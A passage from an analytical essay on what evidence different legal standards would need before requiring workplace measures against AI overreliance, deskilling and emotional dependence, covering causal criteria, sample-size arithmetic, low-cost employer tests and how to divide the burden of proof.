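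Defenders of regulation can reply that most of the duties in California and China are much milder than a ban. A reminder costs the provider almost nothing and takes a few seconds of the user's time, so, by the reasoning behind the precautionary principle, it needs much less evidence than a restriction would. They are right that the burden is small, but none of the trials of emotional dependence described earlier tested whether reminders work. Marta already knows that she is talking to a machine, and she can close a pop-up without reading it.

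AI providers are well placed to test whether reminders make a difference. A company could show them to a random half of its adult users for six months and compare how long the two groups spend talking to the AI. It could also ask volunteers in both groups how often they see their friends. A regulator could require such a test before making reminders compulsory, and drop the rule if they made no difference.

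## What evidence would each harm need under each standard?

Experiments have shown that AI can lead people to accept wrong answers, learn less from a task and grow more attached to a chatbot, but not that these effects commonly make workers ill. How much this missing evidence matters depends on the legal test and the proposed measure.

The table applies four tests. A German works council needs a concrete hazard at a particular workplace before it can demand protective measures. An Australian employer must do whatever is reasonably practicable. An American safety standard requires showing that a significant risk more likely than not exists. A European precautionary measure requires scientific grounds for thinking a risk is real, and it must be proportionate.

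| Harm | German concrete hazard | Australian reasonable practicability | American significant risk | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Shown: people often accept wrong advice, and too little time to check it is a recognisable workload hazard. Missing: an assessment of these jobs. | Shown: wrong advice can endanger staff or the public in dangerous work, and checks are often cheap. Missing: how many errors get through in daily use, and a health effect in office work. | Shown: a possible route to accidents. Missing: any estimate of how many workers get hurt or fall ill. | Shown: a repeated effect on behaviour, enough for checks in dangerous work. Missing: a link to office workers' own health. |
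| Deskilling | Shown: beginners can learn less with AI. Missing: a loss in these jobs, and a way to rate it as damage to health. | Shown: low job demands are a recognised hazard, and practice is cheap. Missing: evidence that losing a skill harms health. | Shown: lower test scores. Missing: any illness, and its frequency. | Shown: randomised evidence of poorer learning. Missing: studies over several years, and a health effect. |
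| Emotional dependence | Shown: some chatbots increase attachment within a month. Missing: studies of employees, and impairment that comes from the work. | Shown: poor support is a recognised hazard that employers can reduce. Missing: evidence that workplace assistants cause dependence. | Shown: distress in some users. Missing: a rate of illness, and proof that chatbots cause it. | Shown: attachment in randomised trials, enough for mild measures. Missing: how often attachment leads to lasting harm. |

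### The closest calls

Overreliance comes closest to passing the German test, but only where staff lack time to check. The claims handler described earlier has time to check only 20 of the 80 AI recommendations she must approve each day. An assessor could count the recommendations, time a proper check and interview the handlers. High demands with little control are an established hazard, so the employer and the works council could agree on how serious this is without any research on AI. The obvious remedy is a lower quota. A colleague who trusts the assistant completely might still not check, and the council's evidence about workload would not establish that such trust is a hazard.

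Even this case would take some effort. ZBVR online (2017), a German journal on works council law, wrote in a note on the textile retailer's case that the Federal Labour Court had not made it easy for conciliation boards to order safety measures.

Deskilling is a borderline case in Australia because employers can provide practice at little cost. A trainee electrician who never learns to plan a safe shutdown without an assistant is in physical danger when the assistant is wrong, so the employer should clearly provide practice. A trainee accountant is a harder case because there is fairly good evidence that she may learn less, but almost nothing is known about any harm to her health. The low cost of practice lowers the probability of harm at which the employer has to act, but a missing skill is not in itself a health risk.

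For emotional dependence, it is hard to say whether attachment counts as a real risk, because trials have found no clear damage to mental health and nobody knows how often attachment to a chatbot leads to impairment. The case for precaution is weaker than in Pfizer, where doctors already knew what resistant infections do to people when authorities acted on the spread of resistance, an early step towards harm, before patients had suffered. The evidence seems sufficient for an employer or authority to require advance notice before a familiar assistant disappears, but it does not justify a ban on emotional conversations.

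The evidence for each of the three harms is far from enough to support an American standard, because OSHA would have to estimate how many workers fall ill and no study provides the figures for that estimate.

### Does AI use cause the harm?

Such an estimate would also require evidence that AI use causes the illness and does not merely accompany it. *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965) describes nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal. Hill presented them to a new section for occupational medicine whose aims included the study of psychological hazards. Researchers have since applied them to psychiatry and behavioural science, as *Does regular engagement with arts and creative activities improve adolescent mental health* notes. Hill thought that no single viewpoint could settle whether an association is causal and that none was indispensable.

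| Viewpoint | Question | Evidence on AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the effect large? | Often large for accepting wrong answers, moderate for learning, undetected or small for mental health |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Fairly well on overreliance, less well on learning and lost skill |
| Specificity | Is the effect limited to certain people and outcomes? | Rarely tested |
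| Temporality | Did AI use come first? | Yes in randomised trials, unclear for loneliness among heavy users |
| Gradient | Does more use bring more harm? | Heavy users fare worse, but they chose how much to use |
| Plausibility | Is there a likely mechanism? | Yes, such as lost practice or support that is always available |
| Coherence | Does the effect fit other knowledge? | Yes for rare errors, which people also miss in other automated systems |
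| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes for behaviour, learning and attachment, not clearly for health |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Gaming can become a disorder, but only in some players |

The main problem for claims about health is that the effect may be too small to detect reliably. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and Hill argued that any other cause of so large a gap should be easy to detect. Smokers' death rate from the heart disease coronary thrombosis was at most double that of non-smokers, which differences in exercise or diet could more easily explain. Any average effect of chatbots on mental health is probably smaller still, so it will be hard to separate from the effects of other differences in people's lives. But Hill also warned against dismissing a cause just because the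 association is slight.

Hill gave great weight to a gradient, such as the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst results, which looks like a gradient. But *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), which compares Hill's viewpoints with newer methods, cautions that a gradient can easily result from confounding, in which another factor affects both the exposure and the outcome. A worse bereavement, for example, might lead to both more chatbot use and more distress.

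They also suggest a more useful version of specificity, checking an outcome the exposure could not plausibly affect. Suppose claims handlers who use an AI assistant heavily get worse at judging claims. If they also get worse at telephone calls, for which they never use it, the real cause may be fatigue or low morale.

To judge consistency, Shimonovich and colleagues recommend asking whether an effect would carry over to a different population. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports an effect that is robust but hard to transfer. In its first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. A replication found 44 and 3 per cent, and a later experiment found a similar drop when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in much office software. But all the questions were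 about visual details in films, chosen because the AI model would get them wrong.

Other people may resist bad advice much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that already had the right answer rarely gave it up for an AI's wrong one, although they did so more than 10 per cent of the time when two AI systems gave the same wrong answer. An employer could reasonably infer from such studies that its staff will accept some wrong advice, but not how much.

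Hill thought that experiments can provide the strongest support for causation. For occupational medicine, he considered the decisive practical question to be whether changing the environment would change how often the harm occurs. He also complained that researchers too often conclude that there is no difference when they have only found no significant difference, a warning that applies to the month-long chatbot trials.

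Hill accepted that the evidence needed for action depends on the consequences of a mistake. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the fats and sugar they like. The earlier comparison between practice claims and a ban uses the same reasoning.

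### Why a trial does not settle a particular workplace

American courts distinguish between general causation (whether something can cause a disease) and specific causation (whether it did so in a particular person), according to *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for judges (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011). A German risk assessment falls between the two. It has to establish whether the work in these jobs can harm the people who do them, how badly and how probably. No one has to be ill yet, but a finding about students or paid volunteers is not enough.

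The evidence needed depends partly on exposure. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) treats the dose people receive, including its size and duration, as a separate question from whether a substance is harmful. For AI, hours of use are a poor measure of dose. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes how an assistant is set up from which parts of the work its user still does. A person can copy from an assistant designed to give hints, or carefully check the output of one designed to give answers.

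Two studies that Fan reviews show how much the kind of use matters. In one, 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large gain. In the other, with 120 participants, those who had unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than those who had studied in the traditional way. People in the same firm could use the same software in both ways.

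In an invented example, having an AI assistant write every first draft lowers trainees' scores on an unaided drafting test by 20 points, while asking it to comment on their own drafts has no effect. At one law firm, 10 per cent of trainees let it write their drafts, so the average loss is 2 points. At another, 70 per cent do, and the average loss is 14. A perfect trial would measure the 20-point effect, but only an assessment at each firm could establish what share of its trainees let the assistant write their drafts.

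General evidence may also transfer better for some hazards than for others. *The Governance Gap in Psychosocial Risk Evaluation*, a position paper by Metzler, Müller and colleagues (2026), cites a study that compared how people in similar jobs rated their working conditions. The ratings were fairly consistent for conflicting roles and the quality of leadership, but much less so for social relations and freedom at work. Assessors might therefore learn something from similar jobs elsewhere about checking work, but less about emotional dependence, which probably varies with whether people have colleagues to talk to.

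After measuring the exposure, the firm still has to decide how much is too much. For noise there is a common reference point of 85 decibels over eight hours. A score of 65 out of 100 on a questionnaire about workload has no comparable legal meaning, as Metzler and colleagues point out. They describe three ways of deciding when to act:

- Estimate statistically how strongly each hazard is linked to ill health. This ranks the hazards but does not show where action should begin.
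- Compare the firm's scores with a reference group. This gives a clear limit, but a typical score is not necessarily a safe one.
- Multiply how common a hazard is by how severe its effects are. This helps to set priorities, but a severe harm to a few people can disappear in the average.

The choice of method can change which problem an employer tackles first. None of these methods has an established evidence base for the new hazards of AI, because there are no long-term data, reference scores or tested severity ratings. So the employer and the works council would have to agree on a provisional limit, for example that handlers must have time to check every claim above a certain value.

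Local evidence may be lacking only because nobody has looked for it. Arbeitskammer (2021), a guide from the chamber of employees in the German state of Saarland, reports that most workplaces had not carried out an adequate assessment, particularly of psychological load. Staff representatives had been involved in only about a third of the workplaces that had done an assessment.

### Three expected cases in a firm of 2,000

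Counting cases would rarely settle the matter in one firm, even if the employer looked carefully. The 0.15 per cent of weekly users in whom OpenAI saw possible signs of attachment came to 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time, as Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated. If the same rate held in a firm with 2,000 users, the expected number of cases would be

2,000 × 0.0015 = 3.

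The chance of seeing none at all would be

(1 − 0.0015)^2,000 ≈ 0.05.

About one such firm in twenty would therefore find no cases, although its employees were at the same risk as everyone else. Chance would also give about 8 per cent of firms with the ordinary rate a false alarm of six or more cases. About 15 per cent of firms where the rate had doubled would see three or fewer. The real uncertainty is greater, because a firm's staff may differ from the general public.

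Suppose that researchers want to know whether one way of introducing an assistant doubles the rate from 0.15 to 0.30 per cent. They accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none, in either direction, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling. These choices correspond to the standard values 1.96 and 0.84. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

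*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

With unrounded values, this gives about 15,700 people per group, or about 31,400 in total. Sixteen firms of 2,000 users would be just enough if everyone took part. In practice the study would need more, because people in the same firm share managers and workloads, so their results tend to be similar.

The risk would also have to more than double before the chatbot was more likely than not the cause of Marta's illness. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes a federal court in California that used the same reasoning in a 2004 breast implant case. Someone claiming compensation for a rare harm might therefore need a study of more than 30,000 people.

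Detecting a change in average scores takes far fewer participants. Researchers would need about 390 people per group to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. A firm with 2,000 users could therefore detect a modest decline in unaided accuracy or contact with colleagues. But averages would not reveal rare cases of dependence. If three of the 2,000 users deteriorated by two standard deviations each, the average would move by only 0.003 standard deviations.

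### What an employer could measure at modest cost

An employer can test skills by setting staff a few tasks to do without AI, once before introducing the assistant and then perhaps twice a year. The tasks should be equally difficult each time, and the markers should not know who uses the assistant. A short warm-up would help separate lost skill from being out of practice. If the employer introduces the assistant to randomly chosen teams first, the other teams provide a comparison. If each test took half an hour and an hour of work cost €40, testing 50 claims handlers twice a year would cost €2,000 a year in working time.

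The employer could also vary how easy it is to ask for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles used a simulated assistant more when requests cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse after the researchers removed the assistant, though they may already have been weaker at the puzzles. A firm could have some teams write down their own answers before seeing the assistant's recommendation, then compare how they and other teams perform without the assistant a few months later.

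The employer can measure overreliance by planting mistakes in the assistant's output and counting the ones people miss. It should also count how often people needlessly change correct output, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) does, because a handler who rejects everything would catch every planted mistake. The same study found that two kinds of prompt meant to encourage critical thinking led to significantly different rates of missed errors, so an employer should test a safeguard before relying on it.

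Some safeguards also remove much of the benefit of using AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing participants the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. The 5.3-point gain on questions it had answered incorrectly could be due to chance. This gap did not appear with a safeguard that had participants solve parts of each problem without seeing the model's answers, but they were then 25.1 points less accurate on the questions the AI had answered correctly.

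Suppose 50 handlers each receive ten planted mistakes over several months and catch 60 per cent of them. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the whole team, or slightly more because one person's results tend to be similar, and about 30 points for a single handler. The test can show whether the team has a problem, but is a poor way to judge individuals. Experienced staff should take part too, since the strongest teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* were not the best at using AI. The employer must remove the planted mistakes before they reach customers, and should keep them rare, because people who expect frequent errors will check more carefully than usual.

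The employer can assess the working conditions with a questionnaire such as the widely used Copenhagen Psychosocial Questionnaire, which covers workload, conflicting roles and support from colleagues. It was not designed for AI, so the employer would have to add questions such as whether people have time to check the assistant's output. Asking about attachment is more delicate. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) presents a scale with statements such as "I regard this AI as my emotional companion", but few employees would want their manager to know their answer, and some would lie. Asking whether they have someone at work to talk to is less intrusive and more directly identifies something the employer can change.

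The employer should repeat the survey, ideally starting before it introduces the assistant, and record which version people were using. OpenAI estimated that a single update in 2025 reduced undesirable responses in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80 per cent. If that is right, a survey from before the update may reveal little about the product people used afterwards.

Germany's Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *1 ABR 6/18* (2019) that a conciliation board appointed to design a risk assessment has no authority over how the employer checks whether protective measures work. A skills test could be part of the assessment, but the employer and works council would have to negotiate separately over how to evaluate a protective measure such as a lower quota.

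### Privacy and the logs

Conversation logs cannot replace this testing. They can show how often people accept a recommendation and how long they look at it, but Fan points out that even millions of logged conversations do not show what users can do without AI. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their skills.

Only the provider holds chatbot conversations from private accounts. An employer may also have access to conversations from company accounts, but reading them could amount to intrusive surveillance. An employee who confided in a chatbot because she was afraid to confide in her manager would have particular reason to object.

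Consent is a weak safeguard at work. *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers* (Cefaliello, Moore and Donoghue, 2023) argues that data protection law takes too little account of the fact that employees depend on their wages and have less power than their managers. Employees may agree to a test because refusing looks suspicious. If they could lose their jobs over a low score, they also have a reason to use AI secretly during the test.

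It would be better if an occupational physician or a university held the individual results and gave the employer only group figures. The employer would lose little, since a planted-mistake test is too imprecise for judging one person. If a firm announced that three of its 2,000 employees showed signs of dependence, colleagues might still guess who they were, so for rare harms it would be safer to combine the results of many firms.

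### Should the party with the data have to prove safety?

A provider with 800 million weekly users could run the large study that no single employer can, since a comparison of 31,400 people would involve about one user in 25,000. But if the law always requires the injured person to prove the harm, a provider may be better off not studying it. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before its research with MIT. That research included the monthlong trial and survey responses from more than 4,000 users.

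Requiring providers to prove that a chatbot is safe would go too far. No study can prove that a product never harms anyone, because a firm can find no cases by chance. Fully reversing the burden of proof would also give companies more reason to analyse private conversations or withdraw helpful services. Small providers would struggle most, because they have too few users for a safety study.

A fairer approach would divide the burden according to who can obtain the evidence. A large provider can test whether a design increases attachment or weakens learning, and the law could require it to publish the result. The provider does not know whether a claims handler has time to check 80 recommendations a day, but her employer can find out. If she seeks compensation, she can most easily describe her illness, and the law could require the provider and the employer to disclose the records she needs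 to show its cause.

The consequence of not testing should depend on what is at stake. If a large company had credible warning signs and never ran an affordable test, a court could presume that the product was capable of causing the harm and let the company try to prove otherwise. The claimant would still have to show that she was ill and had used the product in the relevant way. A company that had run a sound test and found no effect would not face this presumption. This rule would also address the concern that employers who investigate hazards create evidence against themselves, because failing to investigate would be risky too.

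An employer with twelve staff could not detect even a fairly large effect by testing them. It should be able to rely on the provider's published results and official guidance, and concentrate on what it can observe directly, such as whether staff have time to check the assistant's answers and still do some of the work themselves.
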